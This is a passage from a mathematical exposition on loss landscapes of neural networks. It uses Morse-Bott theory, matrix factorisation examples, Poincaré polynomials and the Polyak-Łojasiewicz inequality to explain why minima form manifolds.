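All this requires y to be positive. At y = 0 the sphere shrinks to the origin and the loss is ¼|x|⁴, whose Hessian there is zero. For negative y the origin is an isolated minimum with the invertible Hessian |y|I. The Morse-Bott property therefore fails only at the target y = 0, where the minimum set changes from a sphere to a point.

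### Matrix factorisation

Belabbas (2020), in *On implicit regularization*, found a much larger family of losses made of this one piece. In matrix factorisation one looks for an unknown n × n matrix of the form UUᵀ, where the parameter U has n rows and h columns, and one knows only q numbers about it. The loss compares q linear measurements of UUᵀ with positive targets yᵢ:

J(U) = ¼ Σᵢ (tr(AᵢUUᵀ) − yᵢ)².

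Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and each Aᵢ is a given symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Belabbas worked out the critical set while studying which of the many solutions training reaches.

A small neural network leads to the same loss. Each of its h hidden units takes the dot product of the input a with its own column of U and squares the result. The network's output is the sum over the units, aᵀUUᵀa = tr(aaᵀUUᵀ), so a training example with input a is a measurement with the rank-one matrix A = aaᵀ.

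Let rᵢ be the rank of Aᵢ. One can write Aᵢ = BᵢBᵢᵀ, where Bᵢ has n rows and rᵢ columns. Now set

Xᵢ = BᵢᵀU.

Xᵢ is a block of rᵢh numbers, and tr(AᵢUUᵀ) = tr(XᵢXᵢᵀ) = |Xᵢ|², the sum of the squares of its entries. So every measurement is a squared length. But in general the blocks are not independent, and changing X₁ may force a change in X₂.

Belabbas's "rank spread condition" removes this dependence. It requires the columns of B₁, …, B_q, of which there are m = r₁ + … + r_q, to be linearly independent. Then any values of the blocks X₁, …, X_q are possible, and some U produces them. If m is less than n, the blocks don't determine U completely. One can add n − m further rows V = CᵀU, where the columns of C are perpendicular to all the columns of the Bᵢ. The map from U to (X₁, …, X_q, V) is linear and invertible, and in the new variables the loss is

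J = ¼ Σᵢ (|Xᵢ|² − yᵢ)².

Each term has its own variables, and V does not appear.

Belabbas notes that the condition holds generically when the problem is underdetermined, but this requires the ranks to add up to at most n, so two matrices of full rank can never satisfy the condition. For the network with squared units, the condition requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates, which is far fewer than people normally train on.

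An invertible linear change of variables U = PŪ, where Ū is the matrix of new variables, preserves the Morse-Bott property. It maps critical points to critical points and changes the Hessian there from H to PᵀHP, with P acting on each column. P maps the kernel of the new Hessian onto the kernel of the old one, and the number of negative eigenvalues stays the same. The sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues generally change, so curvatures computed in the new variables are not always the curvatures in the original weights.

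Nor does training separate just because the loss does. When U follows the negative gradient of J in continuous time, the blocks move according to

dXᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ BᵢᵀBⱼ (|Xⱼ|² − yⱼ) Xⱼ.

Unless the columns of Bᵢ are perpendicular to those of Bⱼ, an error in block j also moves block i. Belabbas describes the motion as gradient flow on the separated loss with a different inner product, which changes how lengths and angles are measured.

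### Why the loss is Morse-Bott

Write ρᵢ = |Xᵢ|² − yᵢ for the error in measurement i, and arrange the entries of Xᵢ in a single column of length rᵢh. The calculation for the sphere then applies to each block. The part of the gradient that belongs to block i is ρᵢXᵢ, and the Hessian consists of square blocks along the diagonal,

ρᵢI + 2XᵢXᵢᵀ,

with zeros everywhere else. (Belabbas's text drops the factor 2 in places. The kernel is the same without it, but the curvature would be half as large.)

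The gradient is zero when every block Xᵢ either lies on the sphere of radius √yᵢ, where ρᵢ = 0, or is itself zero. On the sphere, the Hessian block is 2XᵢXᵢᵀ, with eigenvalue 2yᵢ in the radial direction and zero in the rᵢh − 1 tangent directions. At Xᵢ = 0, the block is −yᵢI, which is invertible. The variables in V add zero eigenvalues, but they can take any value, so their directions are tangent to the critical set. The kernel of the whole Hessian is therefore exactly the tangent space, and J is Morse-Bott.

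Belabbas remarks in a footnote that one could skip the Hessian and check each term separately, because the terms share no variables. This works for any sum F(x, z) = f(x) + g(z). The gradient of F is the gradient of f followed by the gradient of g, so (x, z) is critical exactly when x is critical for f and z is critical for g. The critical set of F is therefore the product of the two critical sets. The Hessian of F has the Hessians of f and g as diagonal blocks, so its kernel is the product of their kernels, just as the tangent space of a product is the product of the tangent spaces. If f and g are both Morse-Bott, so is F, and the dimension, index and value of each critical manifold are the sums of those of its factors.

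*Morse theory in the 1990's*, a survey by Guest, gives the example of the function a cos α + b cos β of two angles. For nonzero a and b it has four isolated critical points, with the same indices as height on the upright torus. If only b is zero, the function does not depend on β, and two critical circles replace the four points, as they do for height on a torus lying flat. The rows in V behave like β when b is zero, since they contribute a flat factor of dimension (n − m)h to every critical family of J.

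In *Irreducible Representations as Local Maxima of a Matrix-Coefficient Functional*, Hung and Kang (2026) describe a Morse-Bott function on a sphere. Its maxima are matrices formed from pairs of unit vectors, and each set of maxima is a product of two spheres after identifying pairs that give the same matrix.

For J the rule gives a complete list. Each of the q blocks is either on its sphere or at its origin, so there are 2^q families of critical points. Let Z be the set of blocks at the origin. Then the family has

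- dimension (n − m)h + Σ (rᵢh − 1), summed over the blocks outside Z,
- index Σ rᵢh, summed over the blocks in Z,
- loss ¼ Σ yᵢ², summed over the blocks in Z.

When Z is empty, the loss is zero. These minima form a manifold of dimension nh − q, with one normal direction for each of the q measurements. Every other family has at least one block with negative curvature, so J has no local minima with positive loss.

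Some of these families are disconnected, because the sphere for a block with a single entry is just two points. If every block has one entry and there are no leftover rows, the critical set consists of 3^q isolated points, in which each coordinate is −√yᵢ, 0 or √yᵢ. Of these points, 2^q are minima. Belabbas gets this case by restricting the loss to a q-dimensional subspace, where it becomes an ordinary Morse function.

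### Two circles and a torus

Take blocks of sizes 2 and 1 with targets y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 4. There are three variables, and the loss is

J = ¼(x₁² + x₂² − 1)² + ¼(x₃² − 4)².

The first term vanishes on a cylinder of radius 1 around the x₃-axis, and the second on the planes x₃ = 2 and x₃ = −2. The minima are the two circles where the planes cut the cylinder. The four families are these:

| First block | Second block | Critical set | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Index |
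|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on its circle | at ±2 | two circles of radius 1, at heights 2 and −2 | 0 | 0, 2, 8 | 0 |
| on its circle | at 0 | one circle of radius 1, at height 0 | 4 | 0, 2, −4 | 1 |
| at its origin | at ±2 | the points (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2) | ¼ | −1, −1, 8 | 2 |
| at its origin | at 0 | the origin | 4¼ | −1, −1, −4 | 3 |

Any path from one circle of minima to the other crosses the plane x₃ = 0, where the loss is at least 4. Within that plane, the loss is lowest on the circle of saddles. The isolated saddles at (0, 0, ±2) have a higher index than this circle but a much lower loss, so the index alone doesn't determine how critical points rank by loss.

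With blocks of sizes 2 and 2 and the same targets, there are four variables and the minima are the points

(cos α, sin α, 2 cos β, 2 sin β).

The two angles vary independently, so this is a torus, the product of a circle of radius 1 and a circle of radius 2. At every point on the torus, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 8, where 2 and 8 are the normal curvatures in the radial directions of the two circles. Near the torus, the PL inequality holds with any μ below 2, because |∇J|² = Σ ρᵢ²|Xᵢ|² is at least 4J times the smaller of the two squared lengths |Xᵢ|², and that smaller value is close to 1, the squared radius of the smaller circle.

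The other three families are a circle of radius 1 with loss 4 and index 2, a circle of radius 2 with loss ¼ and index 2, and the origin, with loss 4¼ and index 4. No critical point has index 1 this time. (The topology of the minimum set restricts which saddles a loss must have.)

The network with squared units gives this same torus if it has two hidden units and is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 1 and 4. The blocks are then the two rows of U, which must have lengths 1 and 2. One dimension of the torus comes from rotating both rows through the same angle, which leaves UUᵀ, and therefore the network's output on every input, unchanged. The other dimension is the angle φ between the rows, and changing it changes the function. On the new input (1, 1), for instance, the output is the squared length of the sum of the rows, 5 + 4 cos φ, which can be anything from 1 to 9, even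 though all these networks fit both training examples exactly. So a function-preserving symmetry explains only one of the two dimensions, and the other exists because two examples do not determine the function.

If the network had a third input coordinate that was zero in both examples, the loss would not depend on the third row of U. The minimum manifold would then be the torus times a plane, which is unbounded.

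The constant curvatures depend on the two inputs being perpendicular. Suppose that they still have length 1 but that their dot product is c, strictly between −1 and 1. The rank spread condition still holds and the minima still form a torus, now with φ as the angle between X₁ and X₂. In the original weights, though, the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at a minimum are

5 ± √(9 + 16c² cos² φ).

For c = 0 these are 8 and 2 everywhere. For c = 0.8 they are 8 and 2 where X₁ and X₂ are perpendicular, but about 9.4 and 0.6 where X₁ and X₂ are parallel. Correlated inputs therefore make some parts of the torus sharper than others, although the separated form of the loss does not show this.

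### When the constraints overlap

Without the rank spread condition the loss can still be Morse-Bott at its minima. At any U where all the errors are zero, the Hessian of J in the original weights is

2 Σᵢ (AᵢU)(AᵢU)ᵀ,

with each matrix AᵢU written out as one long column. If these q columns are linearly independent, the Hessian has rank q. The gradients of the q constraints are then independent too, so by the implicit function theorem the minima near U form a manifold of codimension q. The rank spread condition guarantees this independence at every minimum, because AᵢU = BᵢXᵢ and no Xᵢ is zero there.

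The simplest failure has two weights, x and y. Let A₁ be the identity matrix I, which measures x² + y², and let A₂ be diag(1, 0), which measures x² alone. With both targets equal to 1, the loss is

¼[(x² + y² − 1)² + (x² − 1)²].

The ranks are 2 and 1, which add up to more than the two available dimensions. The loss is zero only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These minima are isolated, so a Morse-Bott function would need an invertible Hessian there. But at (1, 0) both AᵢU equal (1, 0), and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so the loss is not Morse-Bott.

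The circle x² + y² = 1 and the line x = 1 touch at (1, 0) without crossing. Moving up the line by a small amount y satisfies the line constraint and violates the circle constraint by y², so the loss is y⁴/4. Splitting the error between the two constraints lowers the loss. For a given y, the best choice is x² = 1 − y²/2, which gives a loss of y⁴/8. This is the reduced energy of Amdeberhan and Hà, and since it begins at fourth order, the Łojasiewicz exponent is ¾ instead of ½. The remaining critical points, a maximum at the origin and saddles at (0, ±1), are all nondegenerate.

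The failure depends on the exact targets. If the second target is c instead, with c between 0 and 1, the lines x = ±√c cross the circle at four points, all of them minima with an invertible Hessian. As c rises to 1, these points merge in pairs at (±1, 0). For c above 1, no weights satisfy both constraints, and the loss is smallest at the two points with y = 0 and x² = (1 + c)/2, where the Hessian is again invertible. Among positive values of c, only c = 1 produces the flat minima, much as only the target y = 0 did for the single sphere.

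Belabbas expects the analysis to extend to matrices with overlapping ranges, with heavier notation. This example shows that the Morse-Bott property then fails for some targets, even though I and diag(1, 0) commute. But dependence among the columns AᵢU does not always destroy the property. Repeating a measurement with the same target makes two columns equal, but it only doubles that term of the loss and leaves the minimum set unchanged.

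This kind of excess flatness also occurs along whole families of minima. In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) studied an idealised attention layer that separates two classes. They found one family of minima that is Morse-Bott and another where the Hessian has as many extra zero eigenvalues as the input has coordinates.

### A repeated eigenvalue

A function can have a circle of minima without being a sum of functions of separate variables. For a symmetric matrix M, the Rayleigh quotient xᵀMx/|x|² depends only on the direction of x, so one usually restricts x to the unit sphere. Its critical points there are exactly the unit eigenvectors of M, and its value at each is the eigenvalue, so its minima are the unit eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalue.

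To find the curvature, start at a unit eigenvector eᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ and move along the sphere towards a perpendicular eigenvector eⱼ. At angle t the value is

λᵢ cos² t + λⱼ sin² t = λᵢ + (λⱼ − λᵢ) sin² t,

so the second derivative at t = 0 is 2(λⱼ − λᵢ). If all n eigenvalues are distinct, none of these numbers is zero. As *Persistence diagrams of random matrices via Morse theory* (2026) sets out, the quotient is then a Morse function with 2n critical points, the vectors ±eᵢ.

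Now let M = diag(1, 1, 3). On the unit sphere the quotient equals 1 + 2x₃². Every unit vector with x₃ = 0 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so the minima form the equator. At (1, 0, 0) the curvature is 2(1 − 1) = 0 along the equator and 2(3 − 1) = 4 towards the poles. The poles are maxima with both curvatures equal to −4. The function is therefore Morse-Bott, with a critical set made of a circle and two points.

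Guest checks an inverted version of the same function, −z², in local coordinates. Near (1, 0, 0), let u and v be the second and third coordinates of a point on the sphere. The quotient is then exactly 1 + 2v², independent of u, which is the form given by the Morse-Bott lemma. Subtracting 2 from the quotient gives −x₁² − x₂² + x₃², the smallest interesting case of a family that Basu and Prasad (2025) use in all dimensions in *On manifolds homeomorphic to spheres*. In this family, the minima form a sphere of any chosen dimension and the maxima form another. In general, an eigenvalue that occurs s times contributes a critical sphere of dimension s − 1, and its index is the number of smaller eigenvalues, counted with repetition.

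Changing M to diag(1, 1 + ε, 3), with ε small and positive, leaves only four critical points on the equator: minima at ±e₁ and saddles at ±e₂. Tilting the doughnut likewise reduces its critical circles to isolated points.

We can also let x be any nonzero vector. The minima of the quotient for diag(1, 1, 3) then form the plane x₃ = 0 without the origin, and the normal curvature at distance r from the origin is 4/r². The function is still Morse-Bott at every minimum, but the curvature approaches zero as the weights grow, so no single μ works for the whole plane.

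## What the shape of the minimum set forces elsewhere

The four-dimensional loss whose minima form a torus also has two circles of saddles and a maximum at the origin. Changing the loss could move these other critical points or change their number, but could not remove them all. Because a torus has holes and Euclidean space does not, any Morse-Bott loss that has a torus of minima and grows without bound in every direction must have other critical points.

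### Counting holes with a polynomial

The Poincaré polynomial of a shape has the shape's Betti numbers as its coefficients,

P(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t² + …,

where bⱼ counts the holes of dimension j (pieces, loops, cavities and so on) and t is only a placeholder that keeps the dimensions apart.

A point has one piece and no holes, so its polynomial is 1. A circle has one piece and one loop, so its polynomial is 1 + t. A sphere of dimension m ≥ 1 has polynomial 1 + tᵐ. The torus has Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1, so its polynomial is 1 + 2t + t². The polynomials of separate pieces add, and those of the factors of a product multiply, so the torus, a product of two circles, has polynomial (1 + t)², which is the same result. Continuous deformation does not change the polynomial, so Euclidean space, which shrinks to a point, also has polynomial 1.

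### The Morse-Bott inequalities

Let L be a Morse-Bott function on a space M, with connected critical manifolds C₁, …, C_r of index k₁, …, k_r. Then

Σⱼ t^(kⱼ) P_Cⱼ(t) = P_M(t) + (1 + t) Q(t),

and no coefficient of Q is negative. Kirwan and Penington (2019), in *Morse theory without nondegeneracy*, give this form for closed, bounded spaces. If every critical manifold is a point, the left side just counts critical points by index, and Morse's own inequalities follow.

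Q lists, by dimension, the holes that appear in some sublevel set and later disappear as the level rises. The sublevel set at level a contains all parameters with loss at most a, and its shape changes only when a passes a critical value. At an isolated critical point of index k, the set gains a k-dimensional disc (thickened in the other directions), attached along its rim, a sphere of dimension k − 1. If the rim already bounds something in the set, the disc creates a new k-dimensional hole and the set's polynomial gains tᵏ. Otherwise the rim surrounds a hole of dimension k − 1, the disc fills that hole, and the polynomial loses tᵏ⁻¹. (When k = 1, the rim is a pair of points, and filling the hole means joining two pieces.) The left side of the formula counts tᵏ in both cases, so each filled hole makes it too large by tᵏ + tᵏ⁻¹, or (1 + t)tᵏ⁻¹, and adds tᵏ⁻¹ to Q. A critical manifold C of index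 k acts like a collection of such discs, with one disc of dimension j + k for each j-dimensional hole that P_C counts.

For the torus loss J = ¼(|X₁|² − 1)² + ¼(|X₂|² − 4)², the torus contributes (1 + t)², each circle of saddles contributes t²(1 + t), and the origin contributes t⁴. The sum is

1 + 2t + 3t² + 2t³ + t⁴ = (1 + t + t²)² = 1 + (1 + t)(2t + t² + t³).

It is a perfect square because J is a sum of two terms that share no variables, and each term alone has a circle of minima and one maximum, with total 1 + t + t². According to Q, two loops, one cavity and one three-dimensional hole have to disappear as the threshold rises, and one can watch it happen:

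| Threshold a | Sublevel set, up to deformation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to ¼ | torus | 1 + 2t + t² |
| from ¼ to 4 | circle | 1 + t |
| from 4 to 4¼ | three-dimensional sphere | 1 + t³ |
| above 4¼ | point | 1 |

When the loss is allowed above ¼, the block X₁ can pass through zero, which fills one loop and the cavity. Above 4, X₂ can also pass through zero, but not at the same time as X₁. This fills the second loop but creates a three-dimensional hole, which the origin fills at 4¼.

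On an unbounded space such as Rⁿ, the formula also needs every sublevel set to be compact, which in Rⁿ means closed and bounded. Boumal and colleagues mention a function that shows why,

(x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

Its only critical points are (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Both are global minima with an invertible Hessian, so the left side is 2, and 2 = 1 + (1 + t)Q(t) has no solution. The mountain pass one would expect between two separate minima is at infinity. Along the curve where the first square vanishes, y grows without limit as x approaches 0, and the function approaches 1 without reaching it.

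The two-weight network also has unbounded sublevel sets, because its hyperbola of minima is unbounded. Weight decay makes the sublevel sets bounded and leaves two minima and a saddle of index 1. These critical points satisfy the Morse relation, since 2 + t = 1 + (1 + t).

A second condition concerns saddles and maxima, where the descending directions may twist around a critical manifold, like the short direction of a Möbius band. Holm and Karshon (2018) note in *The Morse-Bott-Kirwan condition is local* that the inequalities require these directions to have a consistent orientation, but that this requirement disappears if holes are counted using arithmetic modulo 2, where a change of sign makes no difference.

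### What a hole in the minimum set costs

In Euclidean space, critical manifolds at higher loss must cancel every term in the minimum set's Poincaré polynomial except a single 1. Filling a hole of dimension j requires a term tʲ⁺¹ from one of these manifolds. A critical manifold of index k and dimension m can supply only terms from tᵏ to tᵏ⁺ᵐ.

A circle of minima therefore requires a t² term from elsewhere. In the plane, only a critical set with no ascending direction can supply it, so there must be a local maximum, such as the hump of the sombrero. In three dimensions, a saddle can supply it. The function ¼(x² + y² − 1)² + ½z² has a circle of minima and one other critical point, a saddle of index 2 at the origin. A torus of minima requires two t² terms and one t³ term, so in three-dimensional space there must also be a local maximum.

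These requirements don't depend on how steeply the loss rises from its minima. Kirwan and Penington don't assume nondegeneracy, only that the critical set has finitely many connected pieces. For each piece, they compute a polynomial from a small neighbourhood relative to the part of its boundary through which the function descends. A neighbourhood of a piece made of minima has no such part, so a circle of minima still contributes 1 + t when the loss rises quartically around it, and something must still fill its loop.

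Their main example is the height function on a bent torus. It has one minimum, one ordinary saddle, two maxima and a degenerate critical point where the height looks like xy(x − y), with three valleys leading down. The degenerate point contributes 2t, as two ordinary saddles would. The total is 1 + 3t + 2t², which equals (1 + t)² + (1 + t)t, the form the Morse inequalities require.

### Connected minima

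Two pieces of a sublevel set can merge only at a critical manifold of index 1. When the sublevel sets are compact, a loss whose minima form q separate pieces must therefore have at least q − 1 such manifolds, and if a loss has none, all its sublevel sets are connected.

The sums of spheres include both cases. The loss with blocks of sizes 2 and 1 has two circles of minima, and a circle of index-1 saddles joins them at loss 4. The torus loss has no critical manifold of index 1, and its minima are connected. In the network with squared hidden units, whether the minima are connected depends on the width. With one hidden unit, each training example constrains a single number to be ±√yᵢ, so the minima for q examples with linearly independent inputs form 2^q separate pieces. With two hidden units, each pair of points becomes a circle, no index-1 family remains, and the minima are connected.

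For larger networks the evidence is experimental. Researchers can usually find a path of low loss between two trained solutions, which is called mode connectivity, although loss may be high along the straight line between them. Akhtiamov and Thomson (2022), in *Connectedness of loss landscapes via the lens of Morse theory*, cite cases where accuracy is above 90 percent at both ends of the line and drops to 20 or 30 percent in between. They find mode connectivity puzzling because network losses are commonly believed to have many local minima at slightly different heights. Just above a local minimum that is not global, the sublevel set has a separate small piece around that minimum, so it cannot be connected. They propose that either training stops at saddles, or it reaches local minima but saddles of index 1 lie only slightly above them.

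To decide, they trained small networks with 552 to 8,070 parameters on images of digits and clothing, then counted the negative Hessian eigenvalues where training stopped. Between a quarter and a little under half of the eigenvalues were negative, so they thought saddles were more likely, though they called the experiments preliminary.

The number of negative Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training does not distinguish a saddle from a point where descent stopped just short of a minimum manifold. Most of the eigenvalues lie in a bulk around zero, and slightly negative ones also occur right beside a curved minimum manifold. For the two-weight loss at (1.01, 1.01), the eigenvalues are about 2.06 and −0.02, yet the nearest critical points are all minima.

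Akhtiamov and Thomson's setup also shows why the Morse-Bott version is the right one to use. Adding a very small penalty λ|θ|² on the weights does not in general produce a Morse function, because the penalty has symmetries of its own. Akhtiamov and Thomson, who want a Morse function, suggest that it will, though they grant that the argument is loose. Adding λ|x|² to the sphere loss ¼(|x|² − y)², for example, only shrinks the radius of the sphere of minima from √y to √(y − 2λ), and the Morse-Bott inequalities apply directly to the smaller sphere. A connected manifold of minima also offers a third resolution of the puzzle, since two trained solutions on it have the same loss and no barrier between them.

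### What PL at every point rules out

If a smooth function on Rⁿ satisfies the PL inequality at every point with one constant μ, its only critical points are global minima, so there are no other critical points to fill holes in the minimum set S. If S is also bounded, quadratic growth makes the sublevel sets compact, and the Poincaré polynomial of S must be 1. But a compact manifold of dimension m ≥ 1 has a hole of dimension m, counting modulo 2, so S must have dimension 0 and consist of a single point.

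*Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* (Ben Nejma, 2025) proves this for functions with two continuous derivatives by a closely related argument, and credits an earlier blog post by Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal. The result requires smoothness. For example, half the squared distance to the unit sphere, f(x) = ½(|x| − 1)², satisfies |∇f|² = 2f everywhere except at the origin, where it has a sharp peak. Rounding off the peak creates a critical point with positive loss, where PL fails.

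Unbounded minimum sets are less constrained. For any smooth function g, the function (y − g(x))² satisfies PL everywhere with μ = 2, and its minima form the graph of g, which can be as wavy as one likes. Boumal and colleagues show that all examples have a similar form. If f is infinitely differentiable on Rⁿ and satisfies PL everywhere, then

f(x) = f_S + |φ(x)|²,

where φ maps Rⁿ to Rᵏ, k is the codimension of S, and φ is a submersion, meaning that its k components have linearly independent gradients at every point. Minimising f is thus a nonlinear least-squares problem that has an exact solution and no degenerate points. Moreover, S is contractible, which means that one can shrink it to a point continuously without leaving it. Circles, spheres, tori and cylinders are not contractible, and neither is any set with more than one piece.

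The proof follows gradient flow, in which x moves with velocity −∇f(x). Let e be the excess loss f(x) − f_S. Along the flow,

d√e/dt = −|∇f|²/(2√e) ≤ −√(μ/2) |∇f|,

where the last step is PL. Since √e cannot fall below zero, the whole path has length at most √(2e/μ), with e taken at its start. Every path therefore converges to a point of S. Write π(x) for the end point of the path from x.

The end-point map π is continuous and leaves the points of S where they are, and this makes S contractible. Pick a point p in S and move each y in S along the straight segment to p. The segment may leave S, but π brings it back, so

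(1 − s)y + sp, followed by π,

shrinks S to p inside S as s goes from 0 to 1. For the sphere loss this fails because π is undefined at the origin, where the flow stands still on top of the hump.

To obtain φ, Boumal and colleagues divide Rⁿ into fibres. The fibre of a minimum x is the set of starting points whose paths end at x. The gradient is tangent to the fibres, so f restricted to one fibre satisfies PL, with x as its only minimum. Near x, they change coordinates so that the curvature is equal in all directions. Paths then arrive at x from every direction, and each point of the fibre is identified by its direction of arrival and its excess loss e. Multiplying the unit vector in that direction by √e gives coordinates in which f is f_S plus a squared length. They then map all the fibres onto a single reference fibre by sliding points at right angles to the fibres, which keeps f constant.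 Because S is contractible, the slides fit together smoothly over the whole space.

If S has dimension 0, 1 or 2, being contractible means that S is a point, a line or a plane up to a smooth change of coordinates. A smooth change of coordinates on all of Rⁿ then turns f into a sum of k squared coordinates, so S cannot be a knotted line in R³. From dimension 3 there are exceptions. In 1935, while correcting an earlier claim that none existed, Whitehead found a contractible three-dimensional manifold that no continuous change of coordinates turns into R³. Its product with a line is R⁴, and Boumal and colleagues use such products to construct, for every m ≥ 3 and n > m, a smooth function on Rⁿ that satisfies PL everywhere and whose minima form an m-dimensional manifold different from Rᵐ. They start from the manifold and build the function around it, so there is no reason to expect such minima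 in a training loss. Adding one parameter on which f does not depend also removes the exception.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, reaches the same conclusions from a weaker hypothesis. For every bound ρ, PL must hold with some constant μ > 0 wherever the excess loss is at most ρ, and μ may shrink as ρ grows. This covers, for example, logistic regression with one weight k and two training examples, where the loss is log(1 + eᵏ) + log(1 + e⁻²ᵏ). The loss grows without limit in both directions while its slope approaches 1 on one side and −2 on the other, so no single μ works, but a separate constant for each ρ does. Sontag's shorter proof applies the earlier theorem to a suitable increasing function of f − f_S, which satisfies PL with one constant and has the same minima and flow paths as f. Under the weaker hypothesis, though, quadratic growth holds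 only near the minima.

Convergence guarantees that assume a smooth loss on Rⁿ with PL at every point therefore cannot cover the sphere loss or the torus loss. They also cannot cover the two-weight network, because its minima form two separate branches. Sontag's hypothesis excludes the same minimum sets.

PL can still hold on a large region around such minima. For any a below ¼, the torus loss satisfies PL with μ = 2(1 − 2√a) on the region where the loss is at most a. This constant reaches zero at a = ¼, where the region meets the first circle of saddles. Below that height, the region is a thickened torus with the same holes as the set of minima, so its shape doesn't require any other critical points.

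## Where manifolds of minima come from in neural networks

Minima form continua in larger networks for the same two reasons as in the network with squared hidden units. The training examples are too few to determine the function, and symmetries allow the weights to change without changing the function. More training data narrows the choice of functions but doesn't reduce the freedom that comes from symmetry.

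### More parameters than constraints

Take a network with d parameters and a single output, and train it on N examples. Let Φ(θ) be the list of its N outputs on the training inputs, let y be the list of N labels, and let

L(θ) = ½|Φ(θ) − y|².

The loss is zero where Φ(θ) = y, which is a system of N equations in d unknowns. When d is larger than N, one expects the solutions to form a set of dimension d − N. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that they do, provided that the activation function is smooth, the labels are generic and the network can fit the data at all. (Cooper's letters are n for the number of parameters and d for the number of examples.)

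Counting equations alone does not determine the dimension of the set of minima. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) gives the usual shorthand that N constraints on d parameters leave at least d − N directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. This fails for the model whose only output is the squared length |x|² when the label is 0, because the sphere of solutions is then a single point.

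Sard's theorem shows that labels like 0 are rare. Let D(θ) be the N × d Jacobian, whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th output. A list of labels y is a regular value if the rows of D are linearly independent at every θ with Φ(θ) = y. The implicit function theorem then makes the solution set a smooth manifold of codimension N. By Sard's theorem, the lists that are not regular values have zero volume in the N-dimensional space of all lists. In the squared-length model, 0 is the only such list. If the given list is not a regular value, an arbitrarily small change to the labels makes it one, and this is what "generic" means in Cooper's theorem.

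The smoothness assumption is needed for Sard's theorem, which requires a map from d dimensions to N to have d − N + 1 continuous derivatives. The more a network's parameter count d exceeds N, the smoother its activation has to be. The hyperbolic tangent meets this requirement because it has derivatives of every order, but rectified linear units do not.

A list of labels that the network cannot produce also counts as a regular value, because there is no θ to check, so a separate argument must show that the network can interpolate. Cooper gives one for a hidden layer of at least N units whose activation is zero up to 0 and increases from there. All the units have input weights in one common direction a, chosen so that the numbers a·xᵢ are all different. The examples are sorted in increasing order of a·xᵢ, and each unit has a threshold just below one of these numbers. The first example then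 activates only the first unit, the second example only the first two, and so on. The N × N matrix of activations is therefore triangular with a nonzero diagonal, so one can solve for the output weights one after another.

The same construction works in a deeper network whose last hidden layer has at least N units. This is wider than overparametrisation requires, since a network can have more than N parameters with only about √N units per layer. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (Chen and Moore, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for zero loss on generic data and constructs the minimisers explicitly. Chen and Moore also warn that greater depth can reduce the rank of the Jacobian, which makes gradient descent less efficient.

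At a regular value the squared loss is Morse-Bott along the whole zero set. Differentiating L twice gives

H = DᵀD + Σᵢ (Φᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²Φᵢ,

and the sum vanishes where the network fits every example. What remains, DᵀD, sends a vector v to zero exactly when Dv = 0, which means that v is tangent to the zero set. The Hessian therefore has N positive eigenvalues and d − N zero ones. The gradient is Dᵀ(Φ − y), so |∇L|² is at least 2σ²L, where σ is the smallest singular value of D. Near a given minimum, the PL inequality holds with any μ below the value of σ² there.

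Cooper's own proof of the eigenvalue count assumes only that each equation separately defines a smooth surface and that these surfaces cross cleanly, which is not quite enough. If the error on some example is u², where u is one of the parameters, then its zero set u = 0 is smooth, but its contribution to the loss is ½u⁴, which has no curvature there. The independence of the rows of D excludes this case.

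Whether the loss is Morse-Bott also depends on the power to which the errors are raised. Cooper notes that summing any power p ≥ 1 of the absolute errors gives the same zero set. But the loss has a kink along the manifold when p = 1 and no normal curvature there when p = 4, so among these losses only the squared one is Morse-Bott.

A network with one input, three hyperbolic-tangent units and one output has d = 10 parameters: three input weights, three hidden biases, three output weights and an output bias. Four examples with different inputs leave a zero-loss set of dimension 6. The set is not empty, because three steep units can have their steps between neighbouring inputs, and the output weights and bias can then be chosen to produce any four labels. It is unbounded, because the steps can get steeper without limit. For almost all labels, the Hessian at every zero-loss point has four positive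 eigenvalues and six zero eigenvalues. Each further example removes one dimension. With ten examples, any solutions are isolated, and with eleven generic examples there are none.

This network has only discrete symmetries, except at special points where a unit is idle or two units coincide. Reordering the three units leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight and bias attached to one unit, because the hyperbolic tangent is odd. These symmetries give 3! · 2³ = 48 copies of each solution but add no dimensions to the manifold. All six of its dimensions therefore come from having too little data to determine the parameters, and networks at different points on the manifold generally compute different functions.

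When each example has b outputs, there are bN equations and the zero set has dimension d − bN. In very wide networks, some of this freedom exists for any labels, not just generic ones. If the last hidden layer has m units, a single output depends linearly on m weights and a bias, and N examples constrain at most N linear combinations of these m + 1 parameters. With 500 units and 100 examples, at least 401 directions leave every training output unchanged at any point in parameter space. Cooper showed in the 2020 paper that when every layer is wider than the number of examples, all critical points are degenerate and no local minimum is isolated.

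This count mostly doesn't apply to large language models. They train on more tokens than they have parameters, and the same text can continue in several ways, so no weights predict every next token with certainty. Their minima still form continua, but for the second reason.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes much of the degeneracy in the level sets of the loss to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the network's function. If a family of these changes depends smoothly on s numbers, applying the whole family to one minimum produces a set of minima called its orbit. The orbit has dimension s, or less if some of the changes leave that minimum fixed.

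Rectified linear units have the simplest continuous symmetry. Multiplying the input of such a unit by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c, so the network computes the same function if we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Each hidden unit therefore adds one dimension to the manifold of minima. The orbit of each rescaling is an unbounded curve, like one branch of the hyperbola xy = 1.

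Two linear maps in succession have far more freedom. Let U have m rows and r columns, let V have n rows and r columns, and let the loss be ½|UVᵀ − M|² for a target matrix M. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

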